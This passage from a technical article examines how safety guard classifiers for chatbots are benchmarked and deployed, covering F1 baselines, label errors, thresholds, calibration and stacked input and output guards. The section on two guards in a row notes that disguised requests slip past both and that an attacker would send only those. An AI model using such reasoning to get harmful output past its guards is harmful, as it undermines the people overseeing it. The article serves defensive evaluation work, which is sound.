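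*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a real example from the detection of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, an ensemble of detectors would have 12.8% precision, compared with 56.5% for a single detector, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. This reversed the practical reading of the study's main results.

### What flagging everything would score

A guard that flags every response has perfect recall, and its precision equals p, the share of responses that are harmful, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This formula gives the earlier baselines of 72.9% for BeaverTails and 28.6% for WildGuardTest. Flagging a random selection of responses would score lower than flagging them all.

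A classifier that flags everything would get an average F1 of 55.7% on the six English tests, so Llama Guard 4's average of 69% is less impressive than it sounds.

On BeaverTails alone, Llama Guard 4 (68.6%) and the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 (72.3%) both score below the baseline. Both are still better choices than a rule that blocks everything. The first HaloGuard version flagged 26.0% of the safe responses in BeaverTails, while the rule would flag all of them. When most of a test set is harmful, leaving safe responses alone raises a guard's F1 only slightly.

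#### A comparison of 14 guards

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali of the company Domyn, 2026) compares 14 open guards on 79,331 texts. The baseline matters a great deal for this comparison. All the texts were prompts, so the results are indirect evidence about output guards.

The texts came from four public collections. The researchers kept those that fitted any of eight kinds of harm, including violence, threats, harassment and profanity, along with safe texts from one collection.

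| Source | Harmful texts | Safe texts |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 |
| Total | 43,393 | 35,938 |

Harmful texts make up 54.7% of the total, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 70.7%. Eight of the 14 guards scored lower. The table shows nine of the guards, with this baseline added.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
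|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict mode | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| *Flagging everything* | 100% | 54.7% | 70.7% |
| DuoGuard (0.5B) | 63.6% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| GuardReasoner (3B) | 51.1% | 74.0% | 60.4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 58.6% |
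| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. A guard that flagged every text would therefore rank first. The precision and recall of their top-ranked guard, Qwen3Guard, imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe texts.

They also describe Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard as dangerously conservative. Llama Guard 4 missed so much partly because its policy has no category for profanity. It missed 87.9% of the profanity but only 19.3% of the violence. A guard that correctly applied such a policy would still score poorly on this test.

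#### All the safe texts come from one place

The researchers acknowledge that every safe text comes from RealToxicityPrompts, and this is a serious flaw. A guard cannot raise a false alarm on the other three sources, so its precision there is always 100%. A rule that flagged everything from those three sources and nothing from RealToxicityPrompts would get an F1 of 42.8%, higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's, without detecting any harm. BeaverTails contains plenty of safe question-and-answer pairs, but this benchmark includes none of them.

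RealToxicityPrompts alone gives a fairer comparison. The baseline there is 63.7%, and only five of the 14 guards beat it. The best, Nemotron Safety Guard, scored 70.0%.

Even those scores can count a correct decision as an error. Each opening in RealToxicityPrompts comes with a continuation, and both have toxicity scores from Perspective API. The researchers averaged the two scores for each kind of toxicity and labelled the opening unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. Suppose an opening scores 0.2 and its continuation scores 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the opening is labelled unsafe. A guard that reads only the opening and correctly passes it as harmless would then be marked as having missed an unsafe text.

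#### Moving the cut-off

Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for the toxicity label. A higher cut-off means that fewer texts count as harmful. The guards' verdicts stay the same, but their F1 scores change enormously:

| Cut-off for "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are harmful | 90.6% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 95.1% | 88.5% | 70.7% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
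| Qwen3Guard | 81.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% | 58.2% | 49.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 69.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.6% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 50.6% | 51.3% |

At cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4, no guard beats the baseline. Between 0.4 and 0.7, Qwen3Guard falls from first place to tenth, just behind Llama Guard 4. As the researchers say, the top three guards by recall stay the same at every cut-off, but the top three by F1 change.

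They defend 0.5 partly on the grounds that F1 peaks there, but in their results F1 peaks at 0.5 for only three of the 14 guards and at 0.4 for eight. The guards' scores are, in any case, a poor basis for choosing a definition of harm.

### Choices made after seeing the test

A team that picks a setting after looking at test scores will usually report a higher F1 than a deployer would get.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B version an average F1 of 90.0% on seven sets of prompts, using whichever of its two modes, strict or loose, scored higher on each set. The average is 86.2% with strict mode throughout and 86.3% with loose mode. PolyGuard-Qwen averages 87.0% on the same sets, so Qwen3Guard is ahead only when the mode is chosen separately for each set.

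The Qwen team discloses this by marking which scores it selected. The 90.0% can be read as roughly what a company might get if it always knew which mode suited its policy. The choice hardly matters for responses, where the average on seven sets is 83.6% in strict mode and 83.9% with the better mode for each set.

The choice of mode also decided the winner of the Domyn comparison. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard would have ranked tenth instead of first, with a recall of 46.8% instead of 84.0%.

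#### Thresholds

Choosing a separate threshold for each test set has a similar effect. Lenin and colleagues found that this would add about three points to their average F1, but they decided against it because in a real product there is no way to tell which test set a response resembles.

HaloGuard 2.0 therefore uses one rule for all six tests, although the developers chose its two thresholds on those same tests. When they checked on held-out halves, the average was 83.3%, 0.3 points below the published figure. One might expect such a small gap when a team tunes just two numbers on thousands of responses.

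#### Learning from the test's mistakes

The held-out figure corrects only for how the thresholds were chosen. The developers had also used the guard's errors on these tests to create corrective training data, so both halves of every test had influenced the guard before the split.

The developers kept exact copies of all 12,347 test responses out of the training data and screened for close copies, so the guard probably hasn't memorised any answers. But they still had an advantage, because they knew which kinds of mistake the tests would penalise. Suppose the tests happen to include several harmless uses of "shoot" but none of "execute". Training on the errors would stop the guard from flagging harmless uses of "shoot" but not of "execute", and the score would make it look as if the guard had stopped overreacting to violent words in general.

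F1 on new text may therefore still be lower than 83.3%, and nobody can tell from the published results how much lower. The developers could have found out by collecting errors from three of the tests and reporting F1 on the other three.

A milder version of this problem is very common. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the input guard's training material drew on WildGuard, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, and four of its seven prompt tests come from those collections. The test items are separate from the training items, but a guard that has seen thousands of examples from a collection may have learned its style and labelling habits.

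### Wrong labels

Some of a guard's apparent errors are mistakes in the test. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 had made. They judged that 66.6% were genuine, that 19.4% came from wrong labels, and that 18.1% came from a difference between the test's policy and their own. (Some errors had two causes.)

Wrong labels lower F1 more when harmful responses are rare. If 5% of the labels in each class of WildGuardTest were wrong, about 14 of the 282 responses labelled harmful would really be safe, and a perfect guard would pass them. About 70 of the 1,407 labelled safe would really be harmful, and the guard would flag them. These correct decisions would count as errors and reduce the guard's F1 to 86.5%. On HarmBench, where half the responses are harmful, the same rate of wrong labels would reduce it only to 95%.

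Nobody knows how many labels in WildGuardTest are wrong, although Rao and colleagues tried to reduce the number. Three people labelled each item, and the researchers used the majority label. They dropped items without a majority, which were possible because annotators could answer "unsure". They then ran GPT-4 on the set and checked by hand the cases where it disagreed with the annotators. Dropping the unresolved items makes the labels more accurate, but probably also makes the test a little easier than real traffic.

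#### Developers judging their own guards

*HaloGuard 1.0* publishes corrected scores for prompts. The developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's failures and judged that 51.5% were mislabeled examples, including 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting the labels raised average F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

Some of the developers' examples of mislabeling are convincing. One test labels "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" was also mislabeled. Others are more debatable. The developers consider a Spanish request about how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a policy on harassment or privacy could reasonably prohibit it.

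The developers judged the labels by their own constitution, the same policy they had used to train the guard. Their review had no separate verdict for policy disagreements, so a "mislabel" could be an annotator's mistake or a label that was correct under a stricter policy. The gap between 77% and 3% fits the developers' explanation that annotators tend to call borderline prompts harmful, but it would also fit a guard and a review team that share a more permissive policy.

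The developers' claim that the corrected scores are a conservative lower bound is doubtful for another reason. They reviewed only cases where the guard and the label disagreed, so cases where both were wrong in the same way still count as successes. Suppose the guard and the labels are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 18% of cases, so the guard's measured accuracy is 82%. A flawless review of those disagreements would raise it to 91%, one point too high. The overshoot would be larger if the guard's training labels had the same biases as the test labels.

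That example also supports reviewing errors, because 91% is much closer to the truth than 82%. But the review would be better if people outside the company did it, without knowing which verdict came from the guard, and if it included a sample of the cases where the guard and label agreed.

#### Filtering the test instead

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the company Reflection that scores each of 14 kinds of harm separately. To deal with policy differences before comparing the guard with other models on ten public test sets, the researchers had two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, check every label against Reflection's policy. They removed an item if both models marked its label as wrong, which took out 16.0% of the requests and 16.2% of the responses.

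This is fairer than reviewing one guard's failures, since the filter doesn't depend on what Iris got wrong. However, the two judges were also among the models compared. Removing the items where both disagreed with the label removes many of their own errors, which probably raised their scores. The filter may also help explain why many models then scored above 95% on several sets. Ovalle and colleagues take those scores as a sign that the public tests are becoming too easy, but the deleted items were presumably some of the most difficult.

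In a check of the labels for Iris's training data, a jury of language models agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The figure for responses is close to the 82% that Rao and colleagues found for GPT-4. With this much disagreement about what counts as a harmful response, a gap of one or two F1 points between guards doesn't mean much.

### Chance

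XSTest-Response has only 78 harmful responses, so each one changes recall by 1.3 points. HaloGuard 2.0 catches 73 of them, a recall of 93.6%. The standard error of a recall r measured on n harmful responses is √(r(1 − r)/n). For HaloGuard 2.0 that is √(0.936 × 0.064/78), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5.4 points. This margin is rough because there are only five misses. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate here, runs from 86% to 97%.

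F1 has a margin of error too. The table shows approximate 95% margins for HaloGuard 2.0, calculated from its error counts on each test.

| Test | F1 | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 81.7% | ±1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 83.0% | ±1.4 |
| HarmBench | 96.4% | ±1.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5% | ±2.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 71.9% | ±4.3 |
| XSTest-Response | 85.4% | ±5.7 |
| Average of the six | 83.6% | ±1.3 |

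HaloGuard 2.0 leads Qwen3Guard-8B by 0.06 points in the six-test average, which is too small a gap to show which guard is better. On XSTest-Response, HaloGuard 2.0 is also indistinguishable from NemoGuard, at 86.2%. WildGuard scores 94.7%, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance.

These margins are a little too wide for comparing two guards on the same responses, because both classify the same easy and hard cases. A proper comparison would count the responses that one guard gets right and the other gets wrong. That requires the individual verdicts, which a table of F1 scores doesn't contain.

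#### Scores from different set-ups

The margins are also meaningful only if everyone ran the same test. On SafeRLHF, *Shieldstral* reports scores on about a third as many responses as Lenin and colleagues used, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

Researchers report Qwen3Guard's F1 in at least three ways. Its developers use whichever mode scores better on each test, Lenin and colleagues use strict mode, and Mistral's team averages the two modes. On the multilingual responses from PolyGuard's test, ShieldGemma-9B's F1 is 46.8% in one report and 31.8% in another that used a different set-up.

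Lenin and colleagues handle the multilingual case well. They put the scores from the other set-up in a separate part of the table and call the comparison indicative. They give no such warning for the SafeRLHF column, although the lead in their average comes from it.

### Mistakes that count the same

F1 gives every harmful response the same weight. A guard that catches 95 insults but misses five sets of bomb-making instructions has 95% recall, the same as a guard that catches the instructions but misses five of the insults.

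In the Domyn comparison, Qwen3Guard had the highest overall recall but missed 70 of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of requests that chatbots are supposed to refuse. WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard caught all 154. Qwen3Guard's result is odd, because it caught every HarmBench prompt, and a fault in the set-up may be the cause. The overall score would not have revealed the problem in either case, because catching all 70 would have raised Qwen3Guard's recall by less than 0.2 points.

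The Iris guard has a similar weakness. In Reflection's own test, at a threshold where it flagged 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

F1 also leaves out timing. When HaloGuard's developers averaged two models' weights, F1 rose even though the guard got worse at catching harm that begins partway through a response.

#### Misses or false alarms?

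Two guards can have the same F1 and make very different mistakes. On a test with 100 harmful responses, these two both score 80%:

| | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 10 | 35 | 80% |
| Guard B | 28 | 8 | 80% |

Guard A would probably suit a service for teenagers in crisis, and guard B would suit a tool for crime novelists, but the F1 score doesn't help in choosing between them.

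A guard with a respectable F1 score can still make one kind of error far more often than the other. On the English prompts in PolyGuard's test, the 0.8B HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 of 87.1%. It misses only 0.3% of harmful prompts but flags 22.1% of safe ones.

F1 at the default threshold doesn't show whether a company can fix this by moving the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that the model flagged at most 5% of safe items, then measured how much harmful content it still caught.

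| Model | What it judged | F1 at the default setting | Harm caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Requests | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Requests | 88.5% | 46.6% |
| Iris Content Guard | Responses | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Responses | 81.3% | 48.3% |
| Shieldstral | Responses | below 79% | 65.7% |

On requests, Iris and DeepSeek have nearly the same F1 but are 32 points apart at the limit. On responses, GLM has a higher F1 than Shieldstral but catches far less harm.

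According to the researchers, a model that reasons before it answers tends to give its verdict with very high confidence, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. If hundreds of safe and harmful responses all score 0.99 or more, a developer can hardly raise the threshold without missing many of the harmful ones.

Reflection ran this test itself, using the policy that Iris had learned in training, so the size of Iris's lead is doubtful. The gap between GLM and Shieldstral is better evidence, since neither model belongs to Reflection. Even so, it may not be a reason to avoid GLM, because the test varied only the threshold, and a company that wanted fewer false alarms from a reasoning model could also rewrite the model's policy.

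## How should a deployer test a guard and set its threshold?

A deployer usually knows things a benchmark can't include, such as how many good answer​s it is acceptable to block and how serious it would be to miss a harmful one. The most useful measures use that knowledge.

### Measures for a particular product

Suppose a company will accept flags on at most 1% of its safe responses. It needs to know the guard's recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is what Ovalle and colleagues measured with their 5% limit. *ExpGuard* reports this for responses at limits of 1% and 5%, averaged over five public test sets:

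| Guard | F1 at the default threshold | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 28.6% | 57.9% |
| ExpGuard | 78.5% | 30.7% | 55.1% |
| MD-Judge | 78.2% | 31.2% | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.8% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 65.3% | 6.1% | 27.2% |

Llama Guard 3 catches the most at the 1% limit, although its F1 is 12 points below WildGuard's. Aegis-Guard has nearly the same F1 as Llama Guard 3 but catches less than a fifth as much. None of them catches even a third of the harmful responses at this limit. (Many safe responses in these sets are harder than everyday ones, so the limit is probably stricter here than it would be in real traffic.)

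A difference in F1 can also come mostly from the default thresholds. On the response part of ExpGuard's own test, which covers finance, health care and law, ExpGuard has an F1 of 92.7% and WildGuard 77.4%. But at a 1% false positive rate, both catch 64.2% of harmful responses. WildGuard's F1 is lower because it flags responses much less readily at its default threshold.

The company may have no firm limit but still care more about one kind of mistake. F-beta is a version of F1 for this case:

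F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator, and with β = 0.5 it counts a quarter as much. The two guards from the previous section both had an F1 of 80%. Guard A missed 10 of 100 harmful responses and raised 35 false alarms, while guard B missed 28 and raised 8. Guard A has an F2 of 85.7% and guard B 75.0%. With F0.5, guard A scores 75.0% and guard B 85.7%. F-beta still depends on prevalence, so it has the same problem as F1 when the test set doesn't resemble real traffic.

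A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It is the right tool when people review what the guard flags. If reviewers can tolerate half of the flags being wrong, the deployer picks the threshold with the highest recall among those with at least 50% precision. *TWGuard* (2026) builds the curve from the probabilities a guard gives to its output tokens, and uses the area under it to compare models without choosing a threshold. But the area includes thresholds that nobody would use. A guard with random scores also gets an area about equal to the share of harmful examples in the test set, so areas from different test sets aren't comparable.

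The simplest measure of the effect on users is the number of false alarms per thousand real responses. This is 1,000 × (1 − π) × f, where π is the prevalence of harmful responses and f is the false positive rate. If 1% of responses are harmful and the guard flags 1% of the safe ones, there are 9.9 false alarms per thousand. At that rate, someone who receives 20 safe responses in a day has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that day, if false alarms occur at random. *TWGuard* reports that false positives in field use substantially degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

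### From costs to a threshold

If the company can put rough costs on the two mistakes, it can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a response is harmful, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. Letting the response through costs p × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

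A third option is to send the response to a reviewer. Suppose a review costs 1, wrongly blocking an answer costs 10 and a miss costs 50, and the reviewer is always right. Review costs less than letting the response through when 50p > 1, which means p is above 0.02. Blocking costs less than review when 10(1 − p) < 1, which means p is above 0.9. The company should therefore pass responses with p below 0.02, block those with p above 0.9 and review the rest.

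### Are the scores real probabilities?

The cost rule works only if about 2% of the responses that score 0.02 are harmful. A guard whose scores match the real frequencies in this way is calibrated.

To check calibration, researchers usually sort the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the guard gave to its verdict. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. If one bin has 900 verdicts with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and another has 100 verdicts with 60% average confidence and 50% accuracy, the error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, or 5.5 percentage points.

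Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards and found them generally overconfident. When the guards classified responses, their average calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. *ExpGuard* later reported only 3.8% for MD-Judge. The two averages cover slightly different test sets, but even on BeaverTails alone the figures are 10.9% and 0.9%. The teams may have calculated the error differently, so a deployer shouldn't rely on a published figure.

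Temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, divides the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a constant, T. A difference of 4 gives a 98% probability of harm, but with T = 2 the probability falls to 88%. Liu and colleagues chose T on XSTest and applied it to other sets of responses. The average error fell for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 points, and rose for MD-Judge. The company should therefore choose T using its own data if possible.

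Some newer guards seem better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that doesn't reason. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.5%. In the same study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate was held at 1%. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

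Good calibration also helps a deployer decide which cases to send to reviewers. When ResponseGuard handed off the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. But reviewing half of all traffic would be far too expensive for most products. *UniGuard* describes a guard without calibration training that scored well on the cases it decided, but only because it decided far fewer. A deployer should always check what share of cases a guard hands off.

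#### Calibrated for which traffic?

A guard that is well calibrated on a test set can be badly calibrated in a product, because harm is rarer there. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then takes the ratio. To convert this ratio into a probability of harm, Lek, Mălan and colleagues explicitly assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

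If they aren't, Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a guard calibrated on a test set in which half the examples are harmful, the real odds of harm are the odds implied by its score, multiplied by π/(1 − π). The table converts the threshold of 0.02 to such a guard's scale.

| Share of real responses that are harmful | Score at which to flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |

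Even a company that considers misses 50 times as bad as false alarms might need a threshold above 0.5. If 1% of its responses were harmful and it used a threshold of 0.02 without correcting for the mix of safe and harmful responses, a response right at the threshold would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. The correction assumes that only this mix has changed since the test, not what safe or harmful responses look like.

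A guard can have a low calibration error even when its scores near the threshold are wrong, because most verdicts are in other bins. A better check is to label a few thousand real responses that score close to the threshold and count how many are harmful. The deployer can also skip calibration, try every threshold on its own labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### A public comparison for making a shortlist

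Most published comparisons come from guard developers. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis published a comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards in it, but Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently.

Each guard classified 7,232 prompts, of which 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the average F1 across the three sets, weighted equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The comparison also plots each guard's recall against its specificity, which is more useful than the average F1 for choosing a guard. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and recall for clinical tools and child safety.

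The speed test is fairer than comparing developers' own figures. Every guard ran the same 450 prompts, one at a time, on the same class of Nvidia chip (B200), except OpenAI's moderation service, which runs only on OpenAI's servers.

However, Artificial Analysis scored no responses. It left the response empty even for guards that normally read one, and didn't use WildGuardTest's response labels. Its timings may also understate how long output guards take, since responses are often much longer than prompts.

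### Testing on real traffic

A company can use public results to narrow the choice to two or three guards, then test those on a sample of its own chatbot's responses. It should run the guards without blocking anything at first, so that the sample includes the responses they would have blocked. People then label the sample under the company's own policy, without seeing how the guards classified the responses.

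A purely random sample is inefficient. If 0.6% of responses are harmful, 2,000 random responses will contain only about 12 harmful ones. The usual solution is to label a larger share of the flagged responses and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a guard has processed 100,000 responses:

| | All responses | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
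| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Let through | 98,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 196 |

Each labelled flag represents 4 responses, and each labelled pass about 65. The estimated recall is therefore 400/(400 + 196), or 67%. Without this weighting it would be 100/103, or 97%. The false positive rate is 1.6% with the weighting and 21% without it.

The recall estimate depends heavily on those three harmful responses. With so few, the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 41% to 91%. A deployer would do better to label more of the passed responses that scored just below the threshold or that a different guard flagged than to label more flagged responses, which would hardly help. The number of harmful responses found in each group should then be divided by that group's sampling rate.

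The false positive rate is easier to estimate precisely because safe responses are plentiful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold set on a random sample of m safe items. If the threshold flags a share q of the sample, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With a 1% target and 95% confidence, the limit is 5.3% for 1,000 safe responses and 2.4% for 10,000. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold. An exact calculation for this one threshold gives about 1.7% with 1,000 responses. Neither calculation limits how many harmful responses the guard misses.

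*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a local test for a humanitarian chatbot. Native speakers scored responses to 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto. The team turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into guard policies in English and Farsi. The guards' scores differed between the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. The guards also often approved claims they couldn't check, such as that an aid organisation exists. Public benchmarks for harmful content would probably have missed both problems.

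#### After the chatbot changes

A deployer should repeat the test whenever it changes the chatbot, even if the guard stays the same, because a threshold that suited the old chatbot may not suit the new one. Liu and colleagues compared guards on ten chatbots' responses to jailbreaks. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 80.0% on Llama 2's responses to 94.5% on Zephyr's, and its calibration error from 9.2% on Qwen's to 37.3% on Koala's. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in how often each chatbot complied, and some of the samples may have been small, but a deployer needs to know how the guard's performance changes whatever the cause.

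### Two guards in a row

Many products have an input guard and an output guard. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 1.0 misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of safe ones, while HaloGuard 2.0 misses 19.5% of harmful responses and flags 14.3% of safe ones. Multiplying these rates to estimate the combined error assumes that the two guards' errors are independent. Under that assumption, when a harmful prompt gets a harmful response, both guards miss it 0.095 × 0.195 = 1.9% of the time. A safe exchange gets at least one flag 1 − 0.957 × 0.857 = 18.0% of the time.

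The 1.9% is probably too low, because the same exchanges tend to be hard for both guards. Suppose one harmful request in ten is cleverly disguised:

| Kind of request | Share | Input guard misses | Output guard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Disguised | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 19.5% | 3.7% |

The overall error rates are the same as before, but twice as much harm gets through. An attacker who discovers this will send only disguised requests, and 30% of those will succeed. In the worst case, the output guard misses everything the input guard missed, and the combined miss rate is 9.5%. Overlapping errors reduce the false alarm rate, but only to 14.3% at best.

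The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly judged the prompt, and Llama Guard 3 has the same fault. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank responses, which can't be harmful, the average probability it assigned to the response being safe was 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one. An output guard that mostly judges the prompt will tend to repeat the input guard's mistakes. The two HaloGuards also share a policy, and Lenin and colleagues leave testing them together to future work.

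When the prompt is harmless and only the response is harmful, the input guard does not help, so the miss rate is the output guard's 19.5%. To find the actual combined rate, a deployer has to run both guards on the same exchanges, as Anthropic did when it measured how many attacks its output guard stopped after they passed the input guard.

### Can anyone prove that a guard works?

Testing covers only the examples someone has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted to prove that a guard catches every text in a region of harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic language.

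Proving anything about a complete language model is too difficult, so the researchers analysed only the last layer. This layer receives a list of numbers representing the text, computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, treated the resulting lists of numbers as points and drew a box around them. The lowest score in the box is always at the corner that combines the lower limit of every number with a positive weight and the upper limit of every number with a negative weight. If that corner scores above the threshold, every other point in the box does too.

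Every box failed, including smaller ones around clusters of similar texts. The single large boxes were bound to fail because they contain all 10,000 points, including texts that scored as low as 0.002 to 0.07. For these boxes, listing the classifier's misses would have shown the same thing.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the points and calculated what share of each distribution was above a balanced threshold and a cautious one. The cautious threshold was low enough to catch every toxic text in a separate test of 100 toxic and 100 safe texts.

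| Classifier | Toxic texts caught, balanced threshold | Share of distribution covered, balanced | Share covered, cautious | Safe texts flagged, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

BERT reaches 100% coverage only by flagging 59% of safe texts. At the balanced threshold, it caught 86% of real toxic texts but only 55% of the fitted distribution, which suggests that the distribution describes the texts poorly. The coverage percentages are exact for the fitted distribution, but new harmful texts aren't guaranteed to fall within it. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover the rest of the model or any kind of harm missing from the sample. They tested none of the public guards, so a deployer choosing one still has to rely on labelled examples.

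## What does open release give, and what does it risk?

A company can test a guard on its own traffic only if it has access to the guard. Most of the guards described so far are easy to get because their developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Anthropic does not release its classifiers. OpenAI has published one guard, offers another classifier as a free online service, and since November 2026 has supplied a third only to organisations it approves.

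### What developers publish

Weights are only one part of a guard, and each part is useful for something different.

| Part | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the guard, test it and retrain it |
| Code | Reproduce how it turns scores into verdicts |
| Policy | See what it is supposed to flag |
| Training data | Check the labels, look for gaps and train another guard |
| Test data | Repeat the developer's measurements |

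The next table lists the main things each developer has published.

| Guard | Published | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Weights, category definitions | 14 categories, which users can edit |
| ShieldGemma | Weights in three sizes | Four kinds of harm |
| WildGuard | Weights, training data, test set | Fixed in training |
| Qwen3Guard | Weights (Apache 2.0), policy, some test data | Nine categories, strict or loose |
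| gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights (Apache 2.0), technical report, documentation | Written by the user |
| Shieldstral | Weights (Apache 2.0), technical report | Written by the user as a yes/no question |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Weights, technical report | 46 policies, 29 of them on harms |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that, in OpenAI's summary, lets anyone use, modify and deploy the models freely. Anyone who passes on copies has to keep the licence and copyright notices, but can use the guard for any purpose, including commercial ones. A model described only as "open weights" may not come with these permissions. A company that wants one of the other four guards should read its licence, and a company that retrains a guard should also check the terms of the training data. BeaverTails, for example, is for non-commercial use only.

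On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Qwen tags the smallest streaming version of its guard as containing custom code. A company using the model would run that code on its own machines, so someone there should read it first.

Publishing only a classifier's weights can leave the causes of its faults unclear. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly judged the prompt rather than the response. Its developers traced this to their training data, in which only 2.2% of unsafe responses had any safe text before the harmful part. An outsider with only the weights could have found the fault by testing matched pairs of responses, but would have had to guess at the cause.

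The Qwen team also published its test of reasoning text, which YuFeng-XGuard's developers used to score their own guard. But the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the test on politically sensitive topics as in-house, so outsiders can read the political part of Qwen3Guard's policy but not the examples behind its 90% score. They could still write their own political test and run it on Qwen3Guard, which wouldn't be possible with a closed guard.

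### What a downloaded guard makes possible

#### Keeping text private

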